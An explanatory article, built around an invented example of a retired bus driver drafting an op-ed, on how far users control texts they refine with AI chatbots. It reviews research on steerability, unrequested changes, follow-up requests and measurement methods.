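# Does refining a text with an AI model keep the user in control?

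## What refining a text with a model involves

People who write with an AI language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, usually ask for a draft, read it, and request changes until the text is good enough. This process is a refinement loop, a series of turns in which the user and the model change the same text. Each turn consists of one request or edit by the user and the model's response. Much of the reassurance people feel about AI writing comes from the natural assumption that a user who asked for every change also decided the result.

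In this invented example, Carol drove a city bus for twenty-six years and believes her city should stop charging fares, because quarrels over fares delay the buses and put drivers at risk. She wants the city to abolish fares on every route next year and cover the cost with parking charges. She asks a chatbot for a 700-word opinion article for the local paper in favour of free buses. The draft opens with a single mother counting coins at a bus stop, moves on to congestion, emissions and fairness, concedes that free travel costs money, and ends by calling on the council to run a one-year pilot on three routes. Over her next three turns, Carol asks for an opening about her own years as a driver, tells the model to drop the emissions paragraph, and asks for plainer language and 500 words. In her fifth turn she asks for a stronger ending, and the model makes the call for the pilot more forceful.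 She likes the article and sends it in under her name.

Carol got every change she asked for. The text also included a pilot, which she had not asked for but did not object to in five successive versions. None of the versions included the parking charges, which she had in mind but did not type.

### How the model produces each version

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. At every position it computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the text so far. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. In a chat, "all the text so far" means the whole conversation: the provider's standing instructions, Carol's first request, the first draft, her second request and so on. Write $r$ for a request and $v$ for a version, and the article at turn $t$ comes from the distribution

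$$P(v_t \mid r_1, v_1, r_2, v_2, \dots, r_t),$$

which is just the token probabilities multiplied together along the length of the article. All that the model has to go on about Carol is in that text. Some products add notes from earlier conversations, but those enter as text too.

In a plain chat, the model writes the entire article again at each turn, although some interfaces let it edit a passage in place. The old version is still in the conversation, which makes the model much more likely to repeat its wording. So most of what Carol doesn't mention comes back, sometimes slightly altered. The pilot stayed in the article this way. Because the model writes the whole text again, a request to shorten it can also change a claim that the user was happy with.

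Carol's first request left gaps because it had perhaps twenty words, while the article had 700. A vast number of different articles would have satisfied the request. The model could have asked her a question first, but once it starts writing the article, it has to produce each next token whether or not Carol has a view on it. The probabilities of the possible tokens come from training, first on a huge body of existing text and then in further rounds that make highly rated responses more likely. A model default is the wording, structure or stance that a model tends to produce when instructions leave the matter open. The single mother and the cautious pilot look like defaults. A second attempt would probably still put someone at the bus stop, though it might be a student instead.

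Some tasks leave more for the model to decide than others. For its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) had a classifier rate, on a five-point scale, how much each conversation left to the model's own judgment. Calculations and translations scored lowest, since the source text largely determines the answer. Websites, games and presentations were among the highest. An argument for free buses has no source text to determine its content unless the user writes one.

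### Four loops

Carol re-prompted the model, describing what was wrong and receiving a new version. Other ways of working with the same model divide the work differently, and Flower and Hayes's 1981 account of writing helps describe how. It distinguishes planning (finding and ordering ideas, setting goals), translating (turning ideas into sentences), reviewing, and monitoring (overseeing the work and deciding when to move from one process to another). Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues used this scheme in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) to sort 109 papers on AI writing tools.

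When users re-prompt, they still do the reviewing and the monitoring. Carol decided what to complain about and when to stop. The model did all the translating, and it did most of the planning because her request gave a conclusion without an argument. She could change the text only by describing what she wanted, so her changes were limited to things she noticed and could put into words.

With inline suggestions, Carol writes the article herself in an editor that shows a possible continuation ahead of her cursor. She presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. The thesis and the order of points start out as hers. She has a veto over the suggestions, since she can reject or undo them, but that is distinct from the power to originate content. How much control she gives up by accepting a suggestion depends on its length, because a paragraph can contain a whole step of an argument. Reza and colleagues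 cite earlier work in which sentence-length suggestions encouraged original content, while paragraph-length ones made writers more efficient.

Carol could also have taken the first draft out of the chat and edited it by hand. She could then have changed any word, and added the parking charges without explaining them to the model. But she would still have inherited the draft's structure, since people who edit sentence by sentence tend to leave the structure alone, and replacing it would have meant doing the work she went to the model to avoid.

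Or she could have written the article first and asked the model to revise it. She would then have chosen the thesis, evidence and order before the model wrote anything. The model would choose which of her sentences to change and what to replace them with, within the limits of her instruction. "Fix the spelling" leaves it almost no choices, while "Make this more persuasive" lets it change nearly everything except the topic, and it might bring in the pilot after all. This loop can also turn into re-prompting, because after three rounds of revision the text in the conversation may be mostly the model's wording, and each further request works on that text.

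Which of these keeps a writer in control depends on what the writer cares about. Reza and colleagues interviewed 15 writers and found that those who care most about content, such as academics, wanted to own the planning, while those who care about form, such as creative writers, wanted to control the translating and reviewing. Carol cares more about what the council should do than about her wording. Deciding what it should do is part of planning, and re-prompting left that mostly to the model.

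How a text gets refined also depends on the product. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor reviewed twelve commercial writing tools in May 2024 for *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (2025). Seven presented the AI as a conversational partner, ten offered buttons, menus or sliders for settings such as length and tone, and nine had one-click functions that left the user minimal explicit control (many tools combined these). Since then, a good deal of writing has moved to agents, which carry out a task with little supervision. Anthropic found that the median conversation producing a blog post or article in its chat app or in Cowork, its tool for longer tasks, had 13 rounds. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session producing a blog post had one human prompt, although the requests were similar. Carol's five turns are on the short side for a chat, and with an agent she might have had no back-and-forth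 at all.

### How common this is

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and academic co-authors, used an automated classifier to sort consumer conversations by topic. Writing, practical guidance and information-seeking made up nearly 80% of them. Writing was the most common use at work, accounting for 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. According to a passage from the paper quoted in National Review, users asked ChatGPT to modify their text in about two-thirds of writing messages and asked for new text in the rest.

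The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence of user control than it seems. It suggests that most people bring text of their own, but it includes translation and critique. In the study's own breakdown, editing and critiquing the user's text made up 10.6% of all messages, well under half of the 28.1% that involved writing. David Deming, one of the economists, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most of the "writing" use was tasks like summarizing documents, critiquing op-eds or cutting 1,000 words down to 800. The classifier also worked message by message. When Carol asks for plainer language in a draft that the model wrote, she is asking it to change an existing text that is hardly hers, and neither category in a two-way split fits that request well.

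Two smaller pieces of evidence are consistent with the two-thirds figure. PsyPost reports a study of students' chat logs in which only 18.6% of 290 prompts asked ChatGPT to write text from scratch. Anthropic's June report provides more indirect evidence. Claude's responses typically require about a year more education to understand than the user's prompt, but the gap is close to zero for blog posts, academic papers and emails. Anthropic tentatively suggests that people asking for such texts usually paste in draft language or source material already in the right register.

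Writing makes up a shrinking share of what people do with ChatGPT. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, analyzed files that OpenAI released in October 2026, which classify a million consumer messages a month. The share fell from 34.1% in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026, and practical guidance has been the largest category since March 2025. The number of writing requests may well have risen, though, because ChatGPT has gained users. OpenAI counted 700 million weekly users in its 2025 study, and its *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of people using ChatGPT above one billion. Creating written and visual materials was still the most common work use on consumer plans in early 2026, despite some decline, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). The data exclude business accounts, which probably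 involve a lot of writing. On Claude, written deliverables such as documents and presentations make up about a third of chat and Cowork conversations. All these counts come from chatbots and related products, so they exclude the suggestions that appear inside mail programs and word processors.

Opinion articles like Carol's are part of this. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran newspaper articles through Pangram, a commercial AI detector whose maker employs some of them. It flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.7% of news articles from the same papers and period. In their full set of about 45,000 opinion pieces published since August 2022, nearly nine in ten of the flagged pieces were "mixed", meaning that some passages look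 human-written and others machine-written. The researchers could not infer how AI had been used in the mixed articles. The detector can give much the same result whether a columnist used AI to polish a finished draft or approved an AI-generated draft after inserting a few passages.

### Two readings of the same loop

People classify such a conversation differently even when they can see all of it. Anthropic sorts conversations into augmentation, where the user works with the model, and automation, where the user hands the task over. In its January 2026 report, it listed iterating on a task under augmentation, which accounted for just over half of conversations on Claude.ai. In June, it gave an example of automation in which a user asks for an edited email and then wants it more casual. A consistent rule may explain both examples, but Carol's five messages would fit either one.

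On one reading, each turn corrects the model toward the user's aim. People often cannot specify a text in advance but can tell at once when a draft is not what they want. Similarly, a witness who cannot draw can guide a police sketch artist to a likeness with corrections such as "longer nose, heavier brow", and nobody would credit the face to the artist. Each of Carol's requests ruled out articles she did not want, and she could ask again in one sentence. On this reading, the pilot stayed in because she read it five times and found it acceptable, and many campaigners settle for a pilot. Authors also regularly accept suggestions from human editors and remain authors.

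On the other reading, the model writes and the user approves. Carol supplied a topic, a side and a piece of her biography. She later asked for changes to the opening, one paragraph, the tone, the length and the force of the ending, but the central demand and nearly all the sentences came from the model. She never saw an alternative article that demanded abolition next year, so she may have said nothing about the pilot only because she didn't notice it. The sketch comparison then supports this reading instead, because it depends on a witness who remembers the face. A witness with a vague memory may start comparing each drawing with the last one. Similarly, by the fifth version Carol may sincerely believe she had wanted a pilot all along.

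Both readings start from the same transcript but diverge on whether the article would have been different if Carol had wanted something else, which is the core of what control means here. A single conversation cannot settle that, so researchers compare many texts and many writers. Two techniques are common in these comparisons.

### Embeddings and random assignment

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content, so that similar texts lie close together. A neural network computes the list, which typically has hundreds or thousands of entries, after training on examples of texts that do and do not belong together. Suppose for simplicity that each list had two entries. One article on bus fares might get (0.9, 0.1), another (0.8, 0.3), and a soup recipe (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

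$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The two bus articles score 0.97, and the first of them scores 0.22 with the recipe. With this a researcher can track how far Carol's text moves between versions, or check whether a hundred people's articles lie closer together when they write with a model than when they write alone.

The measure is less reliable for opinion writing because embeddings tend to reflect topic more strongly than stance. An article for free buses and one against them share most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings can be close together. Replacing "abolish fares next year" with "run a one-year pilot" might barely change the measurement, even though that difference is what matters most to Carol.

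People who choose to use a model, or to use it in a certain way, differ from those who do not, and random assignment addresses this separate problem. In Anthropic's June report, for example, users who delegated more of their sessions to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Delegating may have made them more optimistic, or enthusiasts may delegate more, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot entirely rule out the second explanation. In a randomized experiment, chance decides who writes with the model, so the groups are similar on average in skill, opinions and enthusiasm, including traits that nobody thought to measure. If their texts or views then differ by more than chance would explain, the model caused the difference.

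Researchers can also randomize the model's behaviour. They could give half of a group of people in Carol's position a model that leans toward pilots and the other half one that leans toward outright abolition, then check whether the demands in the finished articles are the writers' own or follow the model's leaning. Such experiments are less realistic because participants are usually paid to write on a subject somebody else picked. They may accept a pilot more readily than Carol, who spent twenty-six years arguing about fares.

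## What it means to control the result

A second Carol might differ from the first only in wanting a one-year pilot on three routes, which is what the article ended up demanding. She could have typed the same five requests and received the same article, since none of the requests mentioned the demand. The demand therefore did not depend on what either Carol wanted. Carol's views did affect which side the article took, because a third Carol who thinks riders should pay fares would have asked for an article against free buses and received one.

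Control is the degree to which the final text depends on what the user wanted and would have differed had she wanted something else. It can vary from one feature of a text to the next. Carol controlled which side the article took and how it opened, but had little control over what it asked the council to do. (Who counts as the author in law is a separate question with its own tests.)

For the user to control the result, texts written for different aims must differ in the way she intends. If a model argued for a pilot whenever she wanted abolition, and for abolition whenever she wanted a pilot, its texts would depend on her wishes but go against them. The difference must also be larger than chance would produce, since the same five requests can produce different articles on different runs. A researcher therefore needs several texts for each aim, to check whether texts for different aims differ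 more than texts for the same aim.

Carol could have typed "abolish fares on every route next year" at any point, and a current chatbot would almost certainly have complied. But whether she controlled the result also depends on what she would have done if a draft had got her demand wrong. A driving instructor with her hands in her lap still controls where the car goes if she would grab the wheel at the first wrong turn. Likewise, a user who would notice and correct any unwanted change to the demand controls it even if she never mentions it. Carol's silence about the pilot counts as control only if she noticed the pilot and settled for it.

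Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, separate what a user could get from what she gets by asking, using control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. They start with a text $x_0$, let the user send inputs $u_0, \dots, u_{t-1}$ from a set $\mathcal{U}$, and measure some property $y_t$ of the model's output at turn $t$, such as its formality. The reachable set contains every value that some sequence of inputs produces:

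$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t)=\{\tilde{y} \mid \exists\, u_0,\dots,u_{t-1}\in\mathcal{U} \text{ such that } y_t=\tilde{y}\}.$$

The model is controllable over a range of values if users can reach all of them from any starting text. It is also calibrated if users get the value they ask for.

Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. After each story, they told the model its score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. None of the three covered the whole scale within five turns. Two did when the first request included five examples, but they often overshot the requested level. In a comparison of model sizes, even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for formality chosen at random. The models people write with are far larger, so these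 numbers may not apply to them. But the distinction between being able to produce every level of formality and producing the one a person asks for still applies.

### Veto, felt control, satisfaction and quality

Suppose the chatbot had offered Carol five endings: a pilot, free travel for under-18s, free weekends, half fares, or a public consultation. She can pick one or refuse them all, and she picks the pilot. Her choice affects the result, because she would have got free weekends if she had wanted them, but only within the range of endings offered. Someone who wants fares abolished next year but doesn't think to type that will probably pick whichever ending is closest.

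*A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025) classes choosing only from the AI's options as "limited control" and uses "full control" to mean that the person can remove or alter what the AI contributed. Removing and altering are different powers, though. If Carol removes the pilot, her article has no demand. To replace the pilot with abolition, she has to supply that demand herself. She could keep rejecting the model's endings, but that only keeps out what she notices and dislikes, and she would get abolition only if the model generated it before she lost patience.

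Still, a menu written by the model can increase control. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool that samples several responses to a prompt, uses the model's internal activity to find the main ways they vary, and turns those into one to three labelled sliders. Sixteen writers tried it and found it less demanding and less frustrating than prompting. Fifteen disagreed that they would have thought to request the same changes in a prompt. If a writer likes a warmer email when she sees one but would never have asked for it, her taste affects the text only because the slider exists. But the sliders, like the drafts, don't reveal a choice that the model makes in every sample. If every sampled draft calls for a pilot, no slider for that demand appears. Writers could define their own sliders, but only for something they had already thought of.

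People can feel in control of a text after doing very little to it. One writer told Carrera and colleagues they were "obviously still in control of the piece" because they had deleted a few sentences. Deleting them was a use of the veto, but how much the writer's aims shaped the piece depended just as much on the sentences that stayed. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), people who make creative work with AI most often defined their sense of agency as control of the process, control of decisions, and ownership. A person can have all of these while following the model's suggestions. People can also feel less control than they have. One participant felt no ownership of any AI output, partly because a logo from the training data had appeared in an image, though the logo had no bearing on how well that person had steered the rest of the image.

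Satisfaction is a better sign of control, but it shows only that the result suited the aim the user happened to have. The second Carol is delighted with her article because it matches her aim exactly, but she would have got the same demand for a pilot even if she had wanted abolition and said as little about it as the first Carol did. Users may also give high ratings to flawed conversations. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study in which people reported on their own chats, one participant sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5 while noting that about 10% of the responses were inaccurate. A long exchange doesn't show that the user is in charge either. Participants reported that 30.0% of conversations with follow-ups failed, compared with 12.0% of single-turn ones, probably because people keep going when the first answer is wrong.

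A change meant to improve the output can take it further from what the user wanted. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) had 1,893 people try to copy a target image in ten attempts. Some used DALL-E 2, an image model from OpenAI, and others used its successor, DALL-E 3. A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt to improve image quality. The rewriting erased 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 in matching the target, because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning. The researchers did not measure whether the rewritten prompts produced nicer pictures, which might have suited someone who wanted an attractive image rather than a specific one.

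The same experiment gives some evidence of real control. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, the images improved by only about half the difference between the two groups. The other half came from the DALL-E 3 users' own prompts, which were 24% longer on average. People noticed that the newer model could act on detail and put more of it in their prompts.

### Two ways to fall short

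If Carol's article disappoints her, the model may have been unable to write what she wanted, or it may have been able to and she didn't get it to. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two. Let $r(x)$ be the score a particular user would give to output $x$. Let $X$ be the set of all possible outputs, and $S_m$ the set that model $m$ can produce. Write $r^*_X$ and $r^*_{S_m}$ for the best scores in each set, and $h(m,r)$ for the output this user ends up with. Her total shortfall is then

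$$r^*_X - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{\left(r^*_X - r^*_{S_m}\right)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{\left(r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m,r))\right)}_{\text{steerability gap}}.$$

Steerability is how close a user with a goal can bring a model to the best output it is able to produce, so a small steerability gap means high steerability. Suppose Carol would give 100 points to the best article anyone could write, and 60 to the one she sent in. Here is how her 40-point shortfall would divide up with three different models:

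| Model | Best it can write | What Carol gets | Producibility gap | Steerability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 90 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| More capable chatbot | 98 | 60 | 2 | 38 |
| Model that can write only this article | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

The more capable chatbot can produce better articles, but Carol is no closer to getting them. The last row shows that high steerability does not guarantee control. As Vafa and colleagues point out, a model with only one possible output is perfectly steerable, because every user gets the best it can produce. Yet users have no control over the article, since it would be the same whatever they wanted. Control over a text requires both gaps to be small for many different aims.

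Vafa and colleagues showed the trade-off with an image model whose results depend on a random starting number. When they restricted the model to a few starting numbers, people could steer it closer to their goals, but it became worse at matching images from other models.

### Copying a picture

Researchers usually don't know what a user wants, so they can't compute either gap. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people a goal. They sampled an output from a model and asked a person to make the same model reproduce it. Since the model had just produced the goal, the producibility gap was zero, and any difference between the person's result and the goal was a failure of steering.

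The study used ten image models and 554 goal images. Each participant saw a goal image, typed a prompt, looked at the result and revised the prompt, for five attempts in all. Other people then rated how satisfied they would be with the result if they had been aiming for the goal image. They rated 60% of the images unsatisfactory. They chose "very unsatisfied" for 27% and "very satisfied" for 10%.

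Revising the prompt helped only modestly. In 62% of cases, raters judged the last attempt closer to the goal than the first, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate ranged from 51% for the worst model to 74% for the best.

Bad descriptions were only part of the problem. In 54% of cases, judges thought a participant's first prompt matched the goal image better than the model's image did. By the fifth attempt, this had risen to 62%. In these cases, the participants had apparently described the right things and the model had drawn something else.

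People's best attempts improved on their first ones by 23% on an automatic similarity score. To find out how much of this came from learning to steer, the researchers gave GPT-4o the first prompt from 100 of these sessions and asked it for variations, without showing it the goal or any of the images. With as many rewrites as the people had made, the best variation achieved 52% of the human improvement, and with twenty rewrites it achieved 87%. Picking the best variation still required comparing each image with the goal. So people could have made roughly half of their gains by trying variations at random and keeping the closest result, which requires being able to reject images but not knowing how to improve the prompt.

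People do better when the task is made easier. In *ArtWhisperer*, Vodrahalli and Zou (2023) ran an online game in which 2,250 players made 51,026 attempts to match target images. The game fixed the model's random starting number at one that made a similar image feasible, and it showed players a similarity score after each attempt. The average score rose from 51.9 to 70.3 out of 100, although a single edit raised the score only 48.6% of the time. The players seem to have made progress by trial and error, using a reliable score to see which attempts had worked.

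### Copying a headline

For text, Vafa and colleagues had five language models rewrite news headlines in a particular style and tone to produce 118 goal headlines. Participants saw the original and the goal, and had five attempts to instruct the model to turn the original into the goal. They could not use words that appeared only in the goal, which kept them from telling the model to repeat the headline.

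Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the resulting headlines. In 47% of cases, with a standard error of three points, they judged the last attempt closer to the goal than the first, so there was no reliable improvement.

One participant had to instruct a model to turn a headline about what James Gandolfini's son learned last night into "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The first instruction asked for something like a skeptical scientific article, and the model's headline already included "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". The participant then added instructions to make it more artsy, include a parent-child relationship, sound less scientific and use fewer fancy words. By the fifth attempt, both phrases were gone and the headline described Michael Gandolfini exploring depths of character. Each instruction had visibly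 changed the headline, but the result had moved away from the target.

Participants could not use the goal's words, which makes the task harder than ordinary writing, where Carol could have typed her demand outright. The experiment covers users who would recognize the right text but have to describe it indirectly, as people do when they ask for a "stronger" ending, and has little bearing on users who already have the words. Participants also had to reach one particular headline, whereas Carol would have been happy with any of thousands of articles that demanded abolition.

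The experiments measure control through requests alone, but real users can also edit by hand. Anybody who could see the goal headline could have typed it in seconds, which would have closed the steerability gap completely. In a 500-word article, hand editing takes more work and fixes only what the user notices.

The headline test also used models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others from 2024 or early 2025. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat newer ones, up to GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, with plain requests such as making a passage slightly more formal. No human had to word the requests, so the objection about banned words doesn't apply. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and measured how far the rewrite's scores were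 from the requested ones.

The method separates missing the target from changing things nobody asked to change. Suppose a passage scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the user wants difficulty raised to 0.7 and formality left alone. If the model returns a text that scores 0.6 and 0.7, it has fallen 0.1 short on difficulty and added 0.3 of unrequested formality. The total movement is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}\approx 0.42$, so the unrequested share is $0.3/0.42\approx 0.71$. The best model in the study, Llama 3.3 70B, had a similar median of 0.718. It tended to make texts more formal when asked only to make them harder to read, and it did worse on requests that went against this association, such as making a text harder but less formal.

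The models were capable of better rewrites. Chang and colleagues found that the best of four attempts by a small Llama model came closer to the request than a single attempt by GPT-4.1. In Vafa and colleagues' terms, much of the shortfall was a steerability gap. Training a model directly to reduce the steering error, using two of the four attributes, cut the average error from 0.300 to 0.119, though the model still made unrequested changes.

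The most recent results are better for users who say what they want. *TurnFlow* (2026) tested nine models in conversations with simulated users across 490 scenarios. All nine passed between 87% and 96% of the scenarios that required keeping track of several stated constraints. If Carol had typed the parking charges into her first request, a current model would very likely have kept them. But the average pass rate was about 25% when the user's goal shifted during the conversation, and about the same when the scope of the task kept growing. A shifting goal is close to the counterfactual, since the user now wants something else and the text should change to match. None of these newer tests repeats the headline experiment with human participants and current models, so the 17% figure is best treated as a result about older models.

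### How much a choice can settle

Suppose Carol types nothing after her first request. The model makes five suggestions, one after another, and she accepts or rejects each. With the model's random draws held fixed, the article depends only on her five answers. There are $2^5 = 32$ ways to give them, so there are at most 32 possible articles, even if later suggestions depend on earlier answers. If 33 people with 33 different aims start from the same request, at least two of them end up with the same article.

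By typing a paragraph, a writer can distinguish between far more aims. Even with only ten sensible options for each word, the writer could produce $10^{50}$ different fifty-word paragraphs. Picking out one would take about 166 yes-or-no answers.

The bound limits how finely Carol's answers can separate one aim from another. Letting the random draws vary would produce more than 32 articles, but the extra variety would not come from her. The 32 articles could still include one close to her aim if the suggestions are well chosen. The bound also counts articles without measuring how much their differences matter to Carol. If one of the five suggestions was to replace the pilot with abolition, her answer to it would matter more to her than fifty words about tone. A paragraph from Carol could in principle select among many more articles, but a thousand different ways of asking for a stronger ending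 might all produce a more forceful call for a pilot.

Vafa and colleagues' last experiment shows that capacity and control can differ greatly. They recruited 500 people to copy images with an older open model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Everyone began with a typed prompt. One group then retyped their prompts and could enter whatever they liked. Other participants saw two variations of their current image in each of four rounds, and either picked one or kept what they had. Three options over four rounds give $3^4 = 81$ possible paths, so their choices could carry only as much information as six to seven yes-or-no answers.

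People who chose between suggested images did better than people who retyped prompts. With retyped prompts, the last image was closer to the goal than the first 54.7% of the time for ordinary pictures and 56.2% for geometric tile patterns. With randomly generated suggestions, the figures were 62.0% and 66.8%. The researchers then used simulated users, who always chose the image closest to a goal, to train the system to pick how large a change to offer in each round. This raised the figures to 74.2% and 70.7%, and the average gain in similarity to more than twice that from retyping.

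Part of this advantage may come from the option to keep the current image, since people who retyped a prompt could not go back if the new image was worse. Still, the result is evidence that picking from a model's options can give a person at least as much control as typing. Seeing which of three tile patterns is nearest to the one a person has in mind is easier than describing that pattern in words.

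The advantage may not carry over to goals that people can state. In *FronTalk* (2026), models built websites for simulated users who knew exactly what they wanted. The models did significantly worse than in ordinary conversations when users stated only minimal requirements and revealed the rest by choosing among the model's options. Carol can state her demand in a sentence, and a list of endings would help her only if it included abolition.

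A question from the model could help her in a different way, because she would supply the answer herself. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), 76 people described a target image to an assistant, which then asked questions for as long as they were willing to answer. They could use any words they liked and look at the image the whole time, but they still left out details that mattered. The researchers compared an ordinary small model with a version trained to ask about whatever was missing. With the trained version, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9, and the exchange increased the final image's similarity to the target by about twice as much. These people had a fixed goal in front of them, which writers often lack. Carol had one, though, and if the model had asked when fares should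 end and who should pay, she could have answered both questions before it started writing.

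## What users ask for in later turns, and whether it lasts

Chatbots often write a full draft before they have all the details, and the user then corrects it. Those corrections give her control over the text only if she asks for something specific, the model makes the change, and the change is still there when she finishes revising. Carol's request to drop the emissions paragraph met all three conditions. Her request for a stronger ending was not specific, because she did not say what demand it should contain.

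### What people ask for

Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, studied follow-up messages in chat logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot (April to October 2024) and WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (April 2023 to May 2024). They kept English sessions with at least two user messages, which cut the Copilot sample from 20.5 million sessions to 2.8 million. They then used GPT-4o to pick out the sessions about writing, which left 250,000 from Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat. The results therefore describe people who replied to the model's first answer, and many users evidently don't.

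GPT-4o then sorted each later message into types, such as restating the request, adding content or changing the style. To see which types went together, the researchers used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of types that account for most of the differences between sessions. Seven combinations accounted for 80–85% of the variation, and most of them corresponded to a single type of follow-up, which means the types mostly didn't go together. This is partly because the sessions were short, with two follow-ups on average.

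The common follow-ups, which appeared in 18% to 30% of sessions, were restating or expanding the request, asking questions about the output, asking for more of it, and changing its style or content. Restating the request accounted for the most variation in both sets of logs, and the researchers compare it to rewording a search query. Explicit praise, complaints and thanks appeared in only 1% to 5% of sessions.

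Some of these follow-ups give the user more influence over the content than others. People who wanted catchy product names or email subjects tended to ask for more options, then chose from what the model offered. People writing professional documents often asked questions, such as what else to list under areas for improvement in an intern's review, and the model supplied the answers. But people drafting résumés, clinical notes or speeches also added their own skills, encounters and personal stories. Mysore and colleagues found that added content was overwhelmingly information that only the user was likely to have, which makes it the clearest sign of user control in the logs.

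Someone reading Carol's four follow-ups in a log would take her for an active writer who knew what she wanted, but couldn't tell from them that she wanted fares abolished next year.

Logs record users' requests, but researchers have to guess the aims behind them. A user may restate a request because the model missed the point, or because she has only just worked out what she wants. When she ends a session, she may have the text she hoped for, or she may have given up or decided to finish it by hand. Mysore and colleagues had no access to the users and did not analyze the order of the follow-ups, so their results can't show how often people had to ask for the same change twice.

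### Vague and targeted requests

*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) tested the effect of follow-up requests by giving models the same tasks and varying only the wording of the follow-up. It used 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, data-science code and competition mathematics, and four models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote a first answer, and a script then sent the same follow-up request eleven times, for twelve turns in all.

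Three of the requests were vague ("improve it", "make it better" and "refine it"). The targeted requests came in pairs with different goals. For ideas, one was for more novelty and surprise, and the other for more practicality and feasibility. The pair for code was speed and readability, and the pair for mathematics was a more detailed explanation of each step and a different method.

The researchers ran the code against tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another language model, checked the mathematical answers against known solutions and rated the ideas from 1 to 10 for originality, feasibility and clarity. The researchers also measured each answer's drift from the first answer, which is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. They made the same calculation for consecutive answers to measure how much the answer changed at each turn.

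The targeted requests worked for ideas. With repeated scripted requests for practicality, Claude's ideas reached near-perfect scores for feasibility and clarity by turn 8. With requests for novelty, the ideas became more original in the early turns and less feasible over time. This is good evidence of control, because users with opposite aims would have got texts that differed in the way they intended. A request only had to move the text in a particular direction, unlike in Vafa and colleagues' main experiment, and this is closer to what most writers want.

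Asking for novelty could also take an idea much too far. Given the keyword "ocean currents", Claude first proposed swarms of tiny sensors that would follow and map currents, which scored 6 for originality and 5 for feasibility. After one request for novelty, it proposed engineered microbes with built-in sensors (8 and 2). At turn 3 it proposed quantum-entangled organisms forming an ocean-sized mind (9 and 1), and by turn 12 it was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography, with the same scores. A person would probably have stopped at the microbes or asked for something more practical, but the script kept requesting novelty.

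How far a request moved an idea also depended on the model. By turn 12, the novelty request had produced a drift of 0.73 with Claude but only 0.38 with Llama, which was mostly repeating itself by then.

Vague requests left the direction to the model, and small differences in their wording affected how much it changed. In the last turn, Claude's ideas changed by 0.169 when the script asked it to make them better and by 0.068 when it asked for refinement. Few users who type "refine" rather than "make it better" mean to ask for less than half as much change, so the text depends far more on the user's choice of verb than on her aim.

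When the task was code, vague requests mainly made programs longer. Claude's programs grew to between 24 and 44 times their original length, compared with 10 to 14 times under targeted requests. Asking for readability raised GPT-OSS-20B's readability score from 8.64 to 9.10. But the stronger models' programs passed the tests most often at turn 1, before any follow-up, and their pass rates often fell to nearly zero by turn 4 under both vague and targeted requests. Part of this drop is probably due to the experiment's design, because at each turn the model saw only its previous answer and the new request, so it couldn't check its code against the original problem.

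In mathematics, asking for more detail worked best. With that request, Claude had 76% of the problems right by the last turn, GPT-OSS-20B 74% and Llama 82%. Asking for a different method often left models below 20%, and Llama reached 44% or less with the vague requests. Llama is a small model, so its lead over Claude on very hard problems is odd. The automatic grader may have scored long answers too highly, which makes the gap between the requests more believable than the exact scores.

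This evidence comes from a script and four models that are now old, and the tasks did not include persuasive writing. It is still the best evidence that users can steer a text in later turns, and it probably understates how well a current model would carry out a clear request.

### Whether earlier instructions last

A model can also undo something it already got right. In one of Javaji and colleagues' mathematics problems, Claude gave a wrong answer twice, found the right one at turn 3 and kept it through turn 6. At turn 7 it went back to a wrong answer and stayed wrong until the end. It had been asked only to improve the solution, and the correct version was still in its context.

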